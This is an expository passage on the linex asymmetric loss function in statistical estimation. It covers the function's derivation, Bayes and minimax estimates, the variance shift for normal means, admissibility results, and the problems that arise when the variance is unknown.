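# The Linex Loss Function in Statistical Estimation: Asymmetric Penalties, Closed-Form Risk and Uses

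## What the linex loss is and how it treats errors

The linex loss function assigns a penalty to the error of an estimate when overestimates and underestimates of the same size do unequal harm. The penalty grows almost exponentially with the size of the error in one direction and almost linearly in the other, hence the name, a contraction of "linear-exponential". The economist Hal Varian introduced the function in 1975 for property assessment, and Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used it to argue that a deliberately biased forecast can be the rational one. A typical user is someone like a tax assessor, for whom undervaluing a property loses some revenue, while overvaluing it by the same amount may lead to an appeal, a hearing and legal costs.

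### Estimators, losses and posteriors

An estimator is a rule, such as the sample mean, that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The guess it produces from a particular set of data, such as a mean of 4.2 from twenty measurements, is an estimate. To rank two estimators, one has to decide how bad an error is. A loss function does this by assigning a penalty to every combination of estimate and true value. The usual choice is squared error loss, Δ², where Δ (delta) is the estimate minus the true value. An estimate that is 3 too high then gets a penalty of 9, the same as one that is 3 too low. The lecture notes *Loss functions and estimation* (2017) point out that the loss function determines the properties of an estimator in both classical and Bayesian statistics, whether or not anyone makes the loss explicit.

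The loss of an estimate depends on the true value, which is unknown, so statisticians work with average loss instead. Classical statisticians hold the true value fixed and average an estimator's loss over hypothetical repeated samples. This average is the estimator's risk, which is a function of the true value. Under squared error loss, the risk equals the estimator's variance plus the square of its bias, where bias is the estimator's average error.

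Bayesians hold the data fixed and let the unknown quantity vary. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the quantity before they see the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes their beliefs afterwards. The Bayes estimate is the value with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. It is the posterior mean under squared error loss, and the posterior median under a loss proportional to the absolute error. Two people with the same posterior can therefore correctly report different estimates if they use different loss functions.

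### The formula

The linex loss of an error Δ is

L(Δ) = b(exp(aΔ) − aΔ − 1),

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x, b is a positive number, and a is any number except zero. Take a to be positive. For a large overestimate the exponential term dwarfs the other two. For a large underestimate the exponential term shrinks to almost nothing and leaves −aΔ − 1, which is a straight line: each further unit of underestimation adds about ab to the loss. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, trace the name to these two halves of the curve. A negative a gives the mirror image, with the exponential half on the side of underestimation.

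A few requirements largely determine the linex formula. *Application of the LINEX Loss Function with a Fundamental Derivation* (Mohammed, Alshanbari and El-Bagoury, 2022) starts from a looser version with three parameters, b·exp(aΔ) − cΔ − b. Subtracting b makes the loss zero when the error is zero. The loss should also be lowest there, since no error should be penalized less than a perfect estimate. The slope, ab·exp(aΔ) − c, must therefore be zero at Δ = 0, so c = ab, which gives the two-parameter formula. The second derivative, a²b·exp(aΔ), is positive for every error, so the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. Zero error is therefore its only minimum.

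The sign of the asymmetry parameter a determines which error the loss penalizes more heavily, and its size determines by how much. With Δ defined as estimate minus truth, a positive a penalizes overestimation more. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026), a review of methods for choosing between statistical models, gives predicting high water levels for flood warnings as a case for a negative a, because underestimates do more damage there.

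The scale parameter b multiplies every loss by the same factor. It can convert the loss into money, but it does not affect which estimate is best. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023), a paper on removing noise from signals, has figures that show how the effects of a and b differ. With a = 1 and b = 1, an overestimate of 4 units gives a loss of 49.6. Reducing b to 0.8 lowers the loss by a fifth, to 39.7. Reducing a to 0.8 instead lowers it by more than half, to 20.3, because a is inside the exponential.

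Because *a* multiplies the error in an exponent, which must be a pure number, its unit is one over the unit of the estimate. A value of 0.1 per thousand dollars is equivalent to 0.0001 per dollar, so calling *a* large or small means nothing without naming the unit. Some papers remove the unit by rescaling the error. *Estimating location parameters of several exponential distributions with ordered restriction* (2025) divides it by a measure of the distribution's spread, and Mohammed and colleagues in one version divide it by the true value, so that Δ becomes a relative error.

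Differences in sign convention cause more trouble. Zellner subtracts the truth from the estimate. Christoffersen and Diebold use the same formula but subtract the forecast from the outcome, so a positive a in their paper penalises forecasts more heavily when they are too low, and their results need a change of sign to fit Zellner's convention. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, also subtract the prediction from the outcome, but they add a minus sign in the exponent. The two reversals cancel, so their a means the same as Zellner's.

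### Where squared error ends and asymmetry begins

The exponential function has the expansion exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 and so on. In the linex formula the terms −aΔ and −1 cancel the first two items of this series, which leaves

L(Δ) = b(a²Δ²/2 + a³Δ³/6 + a⁴Δ⁴/24 + …).

The leading term is squared error loss multiplied by a constant, so it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. When a is positive, the cubic term adds to the loss if the estimate is too high and subtracts from it if the estimate is too low. The ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term is aΔ/3. When aΔ is 0.1, the cubic term changes the loss by about 3 per cent, which is barely noticeable. When aΔ is 2, the cubic term is two thirds of the quadratic term, and the later terms also matter.

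With a = 1 and b = 1 the losses come out as follows.

| Size of error | Loss if too high | Loss if too low | Quadratic term alone | Too high ÷ too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 | 0.005 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 2 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 3.02 | 8 | 16.4 |

An overestimate of 2 produces nearly four times the loss of an underestimate of 2, though at 0.1 the two losses are almost equal. Doubling an overestimate from 2 to 4 multiplies the loss by eleven. Doubling an underestimate from 2 to 4 adds 1.88 to the loss, close to the 2 that a straight line with a slope of one would add. Linex loss is larger than its quadratic term for overestimates and smaller for underestimates. For example, an underestimate of 4 produces a loss of 3.02, while the quadratic term alone would give 8.

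Linex approximates squared error when the product aΔ is small. Authors often state the condition as small a, which is right as a rule of thumb, but an a of 0.01 is not small if errors run to 500. If b stays fixed while a goes to zero, the loss goes to zero everywhere, so b must grow in proportion to 1/a² for the limit to be squared error. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026), a theoretical paper on correcting the bias of estimators, achieves this scaling by dividing the loss by the square of the asymmetry parameter.

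Sample size matters for the same reason. Estimation errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so with a fixed a, more data push the errors into the region where linex and squared error nearly coincide. *Focused Information Criteria* multiplies the error by √n before applying the formula, which keeps the error's typical size steady and preserves the asymmetry in large samples. This scaling is convenient for theory, but an assessor whose costs depend on dollars of error has no reason to become more averse to a given overvaluation because more sales records are available.

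### The best estimate

Write θ (theta) for the unknown quantity and d for a candidate estimate. The error is d − θ, and exp(a(d − θ)) splits into exp(ad) times exp(−aθ). Since d is a number that the statistician picks, it comes outside the expectation, and the expected loss under the posterior is

b(exp(ad)·E[exp(−aθ)] − a(d − E[θ]) − 1),

where E stands for the average over the posterior. That split is what makes linex so tractable, because everything the formula needs to know about the posterior sits in two numbers that do not depend on d. The derivative with respect to d is ab(exp(ad)·E[exp(−aθ)] − 1). Setting it to zero and taking natural logarithms gives the Bayes estimate

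d* = −(1/a) log E[exp(−aθ)].

Zellner derives this for forecasts, where θ is a future outcome and a predictive distribution replaces the posterior. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* repeats the derivation and adds that the second derivative is positive, so the solution is the only minimum. The paper also notes that d* always lies between the smallest and largest values θ can take. The solution does not depend on the scale parameter b.

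To see what the condition for the minimum means, suppose a is positive and the assessor raises the valuation by a dollar. If the house is worth more than the valuation, the increase reduces the loss, but never by more than ab, however far the valuation falls short. If the house is worth less, the increase adds to the loss by an amount that has no upper limit. The best estimate is the point where these two effects balance on average. Whenever there is any uncertainty, that point is below the posterior mean for positive a and above it for negative a.

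Consider an assessor who thinks that a house is worth either $200,000 or $220,000, with equal probability, and whose a is 1 per ten thousand dollars. In units of ten thousand dollars, θ is 20 or 22 and its mean is 21. The formula gives

d* = −log((exp(−20) + exp(−22))/2) = 20.57,

or about $205,700. With b = 1 the expected loss at this valuation is 0.434, compared with 0.543 at the mean. The figure of 0.434 is also the distance between the mean and the best estimate, and this is no coincidence. At the minimum exp(ad)·E[exp(−aθ)] equals 1 and cancels the −1 at the end of the expected loss, so what remains is ab(E[θ] − d*). The smallest expected loss that anyone can achieve is ab times the distance by which the estimate moves away from the mean.

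The formula requires E[exp(−aθ)] to be finite. For positive a, this is a condition on the lower tail of the posterior, because the loss grows exponentially as the true value falls further below the estimate. A posterior with heavy tails, such as Student's t distribution, does not meet this condition, and every estimate then has an infinite expected loss.

The formula for the linex estimate also appears in the economic theory of risk aversion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies how to pay forecasters who dislike risk. It models that dislike with exponential utility, under which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment that a person values as much as the gamble. For a payment Z and a degree of risk aversion r, it is −(1/r) log E[exp(−rZ)], which is the linex estimate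 of Z with a = r. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst receives 93.75 with probability 0.75 and 43.75 otherwise, an average of 81.25. With r = 0.05, the certainty equivalent is about 67.1, which is also the linex estimate of the payment at a = 0.05.

Several facts about risk aversion therefore carry over to linex estimates. As r increases from zero without limit, the certainty equivalent falls from the mean toward the worst possible payment. A linex estimate likewise falls from the posterior mean toward the lowest value the posterior allows as a increases from zero. Liu and Saona also point out that changing the monetary unit changes r but not the person's preferences, just as a changes with the unit of the quantity being estimated. An assessor who reports less than the posterior mean has not miscalculated it, any more than a person who values a risky payment below its average has miscalculated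 the average.

### The variance shift for a normal posterior

For most posteriors one has to compute E[exp(−aθ)] numerically, but for the normal distribution there is an exact answer. The moment generating function of a random quantity X is the expectation of exp(tX), regarded as a function of t. If X is normal with mean m and variance v, it equals exp(tm + t²v/2). Putting t = −a gives E[exp(−aθ)] = exp(−am + a²v/2). The logarithm of this is −am + a²v/2, and multiplying by −1/a yields

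d* = m − av/2.

The best estimate is the posterior mean, which is the best estimate under squared error loss, shifted by −av/2. The minimum expected loss is ab times the size of this shift, or ba²v/2. Cain and Janssen state both results and credit them to Varian and Zellner. The minimum expected loss also equals the average of the linex loss's quadratic term when the estimate is the posterior mean. The shift therefore removes, on average, all the extra loss that the cubic and later terms would otherwise add.

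Someone who ignores the asymmetry and reports the mean m has an expected loss of b(exp(a²v/2) − 1), as Christoffersen and Diebold calculate for forecasts. The ratio of this loss to that of the best estimate depends only on the scaled variance a²v, written here as τ (tau). At τ = 0.25, the mean's expected loss is 6.5 per cent higher than the best estimate's, a difference few people would bother to correct. At τ = 4, it is more than three times as high.

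The variance matters because the loss curve is nearly symmetric close to zero and becomes lopsided farther out. If the posterior is narrow, all the plausible errors lie close to zero, and lowering the estimate reduces the expected loss very little. If the posterior is wide, lowering the estimate helps more, because plausible overestimates reach far up the exponential side of the curve while plausible underestimates fall along the nearly straight side. Christoffersen and Diebold give the same reason for forecasts, where a larger variance requires a larger bias to avoid large errors in the more heavily penalized direction.

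The shift is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it. When a = 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the shift is 0.5, which puts the estimate at the 31st percentile of the posterior. With a standard deviation of 2, the shift is 2, and the estimate drops to the 16th percentile. With a standard deviation of 4, it drops to the 2nd, so the statistician reports a value that the truth almost certainly exceeds. By contrast, Cain and Janssen show that under lin-lin loss, which is proportional to the size of the error but has different slopes for over- and underestimation, the correction is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so the estimate stays at the same percentile however wide the posterior becomes. Using linex means accepting that caution should increase faster than uncertainty. Whether that suits a given problem depends on whether large errors on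 the more heavily penalized side are as harmful as the exponential penalty implies.

In large samples, the normal formula is approximately right even if the posterior is not exactly normal. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* proves, under regularity conditions, that the linex estimate differs from the posterior mean by −a/2 times the large-sample variance, plus a remainder that vanishes faster. The shift is then proportional to 1/n and the random error of the estimate to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes the shift a hundred times smaller and the typical error ten times smaller. In small problems the normal formula can be noticeably off. For the house worth either $200,000 or $220,000, the mean is 21 and the variance 1, in units of ten thousand dollars, so the formula gives 20.5 where the exact answer is 20.57. The formula's answer is about $660 too low because a normal posterior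 gives some probability to values below $200,000, which the assessor has ruled out.

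## Estimating a normal mean when the variance is known

For a normal posterior, the best estimate under linex loss is the posterior mean minus a/2 times the posterior variance. A classical statistician has no posterior but arrives at the same correction by minimizing risk. The standard test case is a sample of n independent observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a known variance σ², such as readings from an instrument of known precision. The usual estimator of θ is the sample mean, X̄. Under squared error loss, any estimator with a lower risk than X̄ at one value of θ has a higher risk at another. Under linex loss, however, another estimator has a lower risk than X̄ at every value of θ, and the reduction has a simple formula.

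### The risk of a shifted sample mean

Consider the estimator X̄ + c, where c is a constant that the statistician fixes before seeing the data. Its error is Δ = (X̄ − θ) + c. The sample mean is normal with mean θ and variance σ²/n, so the error is normal with mean c and variance σ²/n. The linex loss b(exp(aΔ) − aΔ − 1) contains two random terms, and each has an easy average. The average of aΔ is ac. The average of exp(aΔ) is the moment generating function of Δ at the point a, which is exp(ac + a²σ²/2n). Here the scaled variance is τ = a²σ²/n, so this is exp(ac + τ/2), and the risk is

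R(c) = b(exp(ac + τ/2) − ac − 1).

The true mean θ does not appear. Whichever shift is best for one value of θ is therefore best for all of them. The derivative with respect to c is ab(exp(ac + τ/2) − 1), which is zero when ac = −τ/2, or

c = −aσ²/2n.

The second derivative, a²b·exp(ac + τ/2), is positive, so this is the minimum. Setting c = 0 gives the risk of the plain sample mean, b(exp(τ/2) − 1). Hoque, Wesolowski and Khan (2007) point out in *Observed Data Based Estimator and Both Observed Data and Prior Information Based* that this risk depends on the size of a but not on its sign. At the best shift, the exponential equals 1 and the risk is bτ/2. Nagao finds the same two expressions for the coefficients of a linear regression.

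Since exp(x) is greater than 1 + x for every x except zero, b(exp(τ/2) − 1) is always greater than bτ/2, so under linex loss the shifted mean has a lower risk than the sample mean at every θ. This makes the sample mean inadmissible, which requires only that another estimator have a risk that is no higher at any θ and lower at one or more. Parsian (1990), in *On the Admissibility of an Estimator of a Normal Mean Vector*, credits the result to Zellner, who proved it in a 1986 paper on Bayesian estimation, separate from the one on biased forecasts.

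Suppose that σ = 10, n = 25, a = 0.5 and b = 1. The variance of the sample mean is 100/25 = 4, and the scaled variance is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The best shift is −0.5 × 4/2 = −1, so if the 25 readings average 52, the estimate should be 51. The sample mean has a risk of exp(0.5) − 1 = 0.649, and the shifted mean has a risk of 0.5, which is 23 per cent lower.

The benefit of the shift comes from samples whose mean is far too high. If the sample mean is 4 too high, the shift reduces the error to 3 and the loss from 4.39 to 1.98, a drop of 2.41. If the sample mean is 4 too low, the shift raises the loss from 1.14 to 1.58, an increase of 0.45. The shift lowers the loss only when the sample mean is at least 0.48 too high, which happens in about 41 per cent of samples, and raises it slightly in the rest. The sample mean therefore does better more often, but the shifted estimate has the lower total loss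 over many samples.

As with a normal posterior, τ alone determines how much the shift is worth. With b = 1 the figures are as follows.

| τ | Risk of sample mean | Risk of shifted mean | Ratio | Size of shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0151 | 0.0150 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.500 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.39 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 1.00 |

For small τ the ratio is close to 1 + τ/4. In the example, τ = 25/n, so τ is 0.03 with about 830 readings and 4 with about six. The sample mean's risk is less than 1 per cent higher than it could be with 830 readings, but more than three times what it could be with six. The sample mean is inadmissible in both cases, so inadmissibility alone is a poor guide to whether the estimator is worth changing.

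### The cost of a wrong shift

To see what happens when someone picks the wrong constant, write c as the best shift plus a discrepancy e, so that c = −aσ²/2n + e. Then ac + τ/2 is just ae, and the risk becomes

R = bτ/2 + b(exp(ae) − ae − 1).

The second term is the linex loss of e, so missing the best shift by e adds the loss that an error of e would incur without randomness. This formula corresponds to the sum of variance and squared bias under squared error loss. Tanaka (2008) derives it for observations with variance 1 in *LINEX 損失関数の下での一般化 Bayes 推定量の許容性について*.

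In the example, shifting the sample mean by −2 instead of the optimal −1 gives a risk of 0.607. This is still below the unshifted mean's 0.649, although shifts of 0 and −2 are equally far from the optimum, because the loss here penalizes underestimation less than overestimation. Any shift between 0 and about −2.2 improves on the sample mean, so a rough value of a is enough to reduce the risk. A shift of +1, in the wrong direction, raises the risk to 1.218, nearly twice that of the unshifted mean, and conflicting sign conventions in the literature make this mistake easy.

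Tanaka obtains the whole family of shifted means from priors proportional to exp(αθ), for any number α. These priors are improper, meaning that their total weight is infinite, but they still yield a proper posterior. When α is zero, the prior is flat and the linex estimate is the shifted mean. For other values of α, the estimate moves by a further ασ²/n, so α = a/2 brings it back to X̄. Someone with linex loss who reports the sample mean therefore behaves like a Bayesian with a prior proportional to exp(aθ/2). With a = 0.5, that prior doubles its weight every 2.8 units and gives a true mean of 100 about 72 billion times the weight of a true mean of 0. It is hard to think of a measurement problem in which this prior would be realistic.

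### Multiplying the sample mean by a constant

Adding a constant is the simplest way of changing an estimator. Another is to multiply the sample mean by a number k, usually below one, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The error of kX̄ is k(X̄ − θ) + (k − 1)θ. It is normal with mean (k − 1)θ and variance k²σ²/n, and the same two averages as before give the risk

b(exp(a(k − 1)θ + k²τ/2) − a(k − 1)θ − 1).

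Multiplying by k reduces the variance, but θ no longer cancels. In the example, the shifted mean has a constant risk of 0.5, while 0.9X̄ has the following risks.

| True mean θ | Average error of 0.9X̄ | Risk of 0.9X̄ |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 5 too high | 14.8 |
| −20 | 2 too high | 2.08 |
| 0 | none | 0.499 |
| 8.1 | 0.81 too low | 0.405 |
| 20 | 2 too low | 0.552 |
| 50 | 5 too low | 1.62 |

Pulling the estimate towards zero makes it too low when θ is positive and too high when θ is negative. When a is positive, underestimates fall on the nearly straight side of the loss curve and overestimates on the exponential side, so the risk at −50 is nine times the risk at 50. Under squared error loss, the two risks would be equal. 0.9X̄ has a lower risk than the shifted mean when θ is between about 0 and 17.5 and a higher risk outside that range, so neither estimator dominates the other. The choice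 between them depends on what the statistician already knows about θ.

### Which linear estimators are admissible

In 1987, Javier Rojo determined which linear estimators kX̄ + d are admissible under linex loss. Hoque, Wesolowski and Hossain (2017) state the condition in *Shrinkage estimator of regression model under asymmetric loss*: the estimator is admissible if and only if either 0 ≤ k < 1, for any d, or k = 1 and d = −aσ²/(2n).

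Most of this follows from the risk formula. If k > 1, the average error of kX̄ + d varies with θ, but the same minimization as before shows that the risk is at least bk²τ/2 at every θ. This exceeds bτ/2, the risk of the shifted mean, so the shifted mean is better everywhere. If k = 1 and d is not the best shift, the discrepancy makes the estimator's risk higher than that of the shifted mean at every θ.

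A negative k is a strange choice because the estimate kX̄ + d then falls as X̄ rises. The constant estimator d/(1 − k), which ignores the data, has lower risk for every θ. The average error of kX̄ + d is 1 − k times the error of the constant. Since 1 − k is greater than 1, the loss at this average error is at least as large as the constant's loss. Random variation around the average then increases the expected loss further, because the loss function is strictly convex.

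The admissible cases need a different argument. If k = 0, the estimator is the constant d, which has zero loss when θ = d. A rival could match that only by equalling d for practically every sample, so it would be the same estimator. For k between zero and one, *Minimax Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Lund University, gives the result that a unique Bayes estimate is admissible. A rival with no higher risk at any θ would have no higher average risk under the prior. Only the Bayes estimate attains the lowest average, so the rival would have to be the Bayes estimate itself.

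It remains to find the right prior. Let the prior for θ be normal with mean μ and standard deviation ω. The posterior is then normal with mean kX̄ + (1 − k)μ and variance kσ²/n, where k = ω²/(ω² + σ²/n). Linex loss subtracts half of a times that variance, so the Bayes estimate is

kX̄ + (1 − k)μ − akσ²/2n.

Varying ω produces every k between zero and one, and varying μ then produces every d. The estimator 0.9X̄ from the example is the linex estimate under a prior for θ with a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of 6, which explains why it does well for true means between 0 and 17.5. Averaged over this prior, its risk is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the shifted mean.

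The Lund notes give almost the same list for squared error loss. Estimators with 0 ≤ k < 1 are admissible for any d, and those with k < 0 or k > 1 are inadmissible. The two losses differ only at k = 1, where the only admissible shift is d = 0 under squared error loss and d = −aσ²/2n under linex loss. No normal prior yields k = 1, however wide it is, so proving admissibility there requires a limiting argument. A simpler form of the same argument shows that the shifted mean is minimax.

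### Why the shifted mean is minimax

An estimator is minimax if no other estimator has a smaller maximum risk. The shifted mean has risk bτ/2 at every θ, so its maximum risk is also bτ/2. Proving that it is minimax requires showing that every other estimator has a risk of at least bτ/2 at some θ, or comes arbitrarily close to it. The Lund notes do this by finding a sequence of priors under which the lowest possible average risk approaches bτ/2.

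If the unknown mean has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation ω, its posterior is normal with variance v = 1/(n/σ² + 1/ω²), which does not depend on the data. The smallest expected linex loss under this posterior is ba²v/2. Since this is the same for every sample, it is also the lowest average risk that any estimator can have under the prior. An estimator's largest risk is at least its average risk, so it is at least ba²v/2. As ω grows, v rises toward σ²/n and the lower bound rises toward bτ/2. No estimator can therefore have a largest risk below bτ/2, which is the risk of the shifted mean.

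In the example, the lower bound is 0.25 when ω = 2, 0.45 when ω = 6, 0.495 when ω = 20 and 0.4998 when ω = 100. The Lund notes use the same priors to prove that the unshifted mean is minimax under squared error loss, but it is not minimax under linex loss because its risk there is 0.649 everywhere.

The same priors also settle the case k = 1. Suppose another estimator had a risk no higher than bτ/2 anywhere and lower at one value of θ. Because risk varies continuously with θ, that estimator would be better by at least some fixed amount over an interval. Under a wide normal prior, the probability of that interval is roughly proportional to 1/ω, and so is the estimator's advantage in average risk. But the shifted mean's average risk exceeds the lowest possible only by an amount proportional to 1/ω², which shrinks faster as ω grows. For a wide enough prior, the other estimator would therefore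 have an average risk below the lowest possible, a contradiction. The Lund notes give this proof for the sample mean under squared error loss, and it carries over because the lowest average risk differs only by the constant factor ba²/2.

Tanaka proves a more general theorem, which covers estimates from flat and other improper priors without requiring the estimator to be linear. Each prior has an associated positive function γ(θ), and the estimate is admissible if the area under 1/γ is infinite in both directions. With a flat prior and normal data, γ is constant and the condition holds. With the tilted priors exp(αθ), γ grows exponentially on one side, so the area under 1/γ on that side is finite. The theorem then does not settle whether the estimates are admissible, but the risk formula shows that they are not. Tanaka (2012), in *Admissibility under the LINEX loss function in non-regular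 case*, extends the method to distributions whose endpoints depend on θ. For a uniform distribution between θ and θ + 1, the estimate from a flat prior is again admissible and again dominates the estimates from tilted priors.

Parsian showed in 1989 that the shifted mean is the only estimator of the form kX̄ + d that is both minimax and admissible. This can be verified from the risk formulas. If k is not 1, the average error grows without limit as θ moves away from some central value. The risk then grows without limit too, and the estimator cannot be minimax. If k = 1 but d differs from the shifted mean's, the risk is constant but higher than bτ/2.

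The minimax proof relies on priors that spread over the entire number line. Constant risk is a strong guarantee when nothing is known about θ, but a statistician often knows that θ lies within certain limits, and the guarantee is less attractive when most values can be ruled out. Karimnezhad (2013), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean Under the LINEX Loss Function*, studies a normal mean that must lie between −m and m. The paper proves that the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value within the limits under which the data are most probable, is inadmissible. It proposes the linex Bayes estimate from a uniform prior on the interval as an alternative. No single estimator is best throughout the interval, and the recommendation depends on where θ is likely to be.

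### Unbiased in a different sense

The shifted mean is biased in the ordinary sense. Its average error is −aσ²/2n, or −1 in the example, and the estimate is too high in only 31 per cent of samples. Bias adds to the risk under squared error loss, but the ordinary definition of bias is itself tied to that loss.

Erich Lehmann proposed a definition that works for any loss. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates are, on average, at least as close to the true value as to any other value, with the loss function as the measure of closeness. Write δ for the estimator and θ′ for a candidate value. Under squared error loss, the average of (δ − θ′)² is smallest when θ′ equals the average of δ. The definition therefore requires the average estimate to equal the true value, which is the usual condition. Under linex loss, the quantity to minimize over θ′ is

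E[exp(a(δ − θ′)) − a(δ − θ′) − 1].

Its derivative is a(1 − E[exp(a(δ − θ′))]). For the minimum to fall at the true value, the estimator must satisfy

E[exp(aΔ)] = 1.

The shifted mean meets this condition, since E[exp(aΔ)] = exp(ac + τ/2) and the best shift makes the exponent zero. For the sample mean, the expectation is exp(τ/2), or 1.65 in the example. Both forms of unbiasedness require the average slope of the loss curve to be zero. The slope is 2Δ for squared error loss and ab(exp(aΔ) − 1) for linex loss. If the average slope is not zero, shifting every estimate slightly in one direction lowers the risk.

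For estimators of the form X̄ + c, the unbiasedness condition is therefore the same as the equation for the best shift. In *LINEX unbiasedness in a prediction problem*, Xiao proves a related result for predictors in a location family, a set of distributions that differ only in where they are centred. The best predictor that is unbiased in Lehmann's sense is also the best equivariant one. A predictor is equivariant if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the prediction.

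An estimator with any random error cannot be unbiased in both senses, because the exponential function is convex and an average error of zero therefore makes E[exp(aΔ)] greater than 1. The loss function determines which kind of unbiasedness to choose. Even under squared error loss, less bias does not guarantee a smaller typical error. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* reports a simulation with 50 observations from a gamma distribution whose scale is 1. A bias correction changes the average error of the scale estimate from −0.019 to 0.015 but slightly raises the root mean squared error, from 0.209 to 0.213.

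Averaging preserves ordinary unbiasedness but generally not linex unbiasedness. Suppose that two laboratories each take 25 readings of the same quantity, and each shifts its mean by −1. Averaging their reports gives the mean of all 50 readings shifted by −1. The variance of that mean is only 2, so the right shift is −0.5. The average of the two reports has a risk of 0.279, barely better than the 0.284 of the unshifted mean of 50 readings, while the correctly shifted mean has a risk of 0.25. With more laboratories, the combined estimate soon becomes worse than the unshifted mean. Laboratories that expect others to combine their results should therefore publish the sample mean and its variance, and leave the shift to whoever makes the final decision.

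### Larger samples and other models

The size of the shift is proportional to 1/n and the standard error to 1/√n, so their ratio, aσ/(2√n) or half the square root of τ, shrinks as n grows. Suppose σ = 10 and a = 0.5. With four readings, the shift is −6.25 and the standard error is 5. With 100 readings, the shift is −0.25 and the standard error is 1. With 2,500 readings, the shift is −0.01 and the standard error is 0.2. The sample mean's risk is seven times that of the shifted mean with four readings, but only 0.25 per cent higher with 2,500.

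The large-sample form of the shift, −a/2 times the variance, is one case of a wider theorem in *Invariant Measures as Estimators*. Under regularity conditions, any two losses that are lowest at the same value and curve upwards there give estimates with the same leading random error, and these estimates differ only by a term that is typically of order 1/n. For linex and squared error loss, the paper works out that term for any smooth function f(θ) of the unknown quantity. When there is a single unknown and the estimates come from a posterior, the difference is approximately

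−(a/2) × f′(θ)² × V,

where f′ is the slope of f and V is the large-sample variance of the estimate of θ. For a normal mean, with f(θ) = θ and V = σ²/n, this is the familiar −aσ²/2n.

Suppose a surveyor measures the side of a square plot as 50 metres, with a standard error of 0.1 metres, and the losses depend on the area. Near 50 metres, the area grows by about 100 square metres per metre of side, so the variance of the estimated area is about 100² × 0.01 = 100. With a = 0.02 per square metre, the surveyor should report about 1 square metre less than the posterior mean of the area.

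The theorem also applies to distributions other than posteriors. The paper considers a point that moves randomly through the possible values of θ, pulled towards values that fit the data well and disturbed by noise. Over a long time, the point visits each region with a stable frequency, and these frequencies form a probability distribution from which one can compute estimates. The strength of the noise is called the temperature. At a temperature of one, with a suitable pull from the prior, the distribution is the posterior. At zero there is no noise, and the point can settle at the maximum likelihood estimate. The linex shift is proportional to the temperature, so applying linex loss to a single best-fitting value leaves it unchanged. The correction depends on the spread of the distribution, so it cannot be computed from a point estimate alone.

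The paper also splits the ordinary bias of a linex estimate into the shift and a second part, which comes from the model and the prior and would also be present under squared error loss. Both parts are typically of order 1/n, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other as the sample grows. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the second part is zero. The paper's main purpose is to remove ordinary bias, and its correction can also do this for linex estimates. For a normal mean, however, the corrected estimate is the sample mean, which has a higher linex risk than the uncorrected estimate.

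## Unknown variance, regression and several means

The best shift for a normal mean, −aσ²/2n, depends on the variance σ², which is usually unknown and has to be estimated from the same sample as the mean. Under the standard Bayesian prior, every estimate of the mean then has infinite expected linex loss. A classical statistician can replace σ² in the shift with the sample variance, which usually increases the risk only slightly.

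### Why the standard Bayesian answer breaks down

The sample variance s² is the sum of squared deviations from X̄ divided by n − 1. The standard prior for expressing ignorance about θ and σ² is flat in θ and proportional to 1/σ². It gives θ a Student t posterior with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on X̄ with scale s/√n. This posterior resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, which allow for the chance that s² understates σ².

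An informative prior does not necessarily help. Van Niekerk and Bekker show in *Bayesian Estimators of the Location Parameter of the Normal Distribution* that the usual choice, a normal prior for the mean and an inverse gamma prior for the variance, also leads to a Student t posterior for the mean. The linex estimate then requires the moment generating function of the Student t. They call this function unknown and try to estimate it by simulation, but simulation cannot estimate it because it is infinite everywhere except at zero.

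The infinite expected loss is easy to miss in a computation. With 25 readings, s = 10 and a = 0.5, the standard error is 2. The expected loss depends on the integral of exp(−aθ) times the posterior density. As θ decreases from X̄, this product peaks at one standard error below X̄, falls to a negligible value at 24 standard errors, and then rises again. Past about 65 standard errors it exceeds its earlier peak and keeps growing. A numerical integration that stops at 20 standard errors therefore gives a plausible finite value, even though the integral diverges.

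For a fixed σ², the average of exp(−aθ) is finite and equals exp(−aX̄ + a²σ²/2n). Averaging over σ² as well gives an infinite result, because the posterior probability of a very large variance falls only like a power of the variance, while exp(a²σ²/2n) grows exponentially. A prior that makes large variances exponentially improbable can keep the average finite. *Bayes Estimation Using a LINEX Loss Function* (1990), another paper by Parsian, puts an inverse Gaussian prior on the precision 1/σ² and obtains a unique Bayes estimate. Such a prior contains a factor exp(−κσ²/2) for some constant κ. If the prior for θ is flat, the expected loss is finite whenever κ exceeds a²/n. That condition is awkward, since beliefs about the variance should not depend on how heavily errors are penalized. Bounded versions of the loss keep the expected loss finite without restricting the prior.

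### Putting the sample variance into the shift

In a risk calculation, σ² is fixed, so the errors of the sample mean are normal and its linex risk is finite even when σ² is unknown. Zellner replaces σ² with s² in the shift, which gives the estimate X̄ − as²/(2n) for a sample mean.

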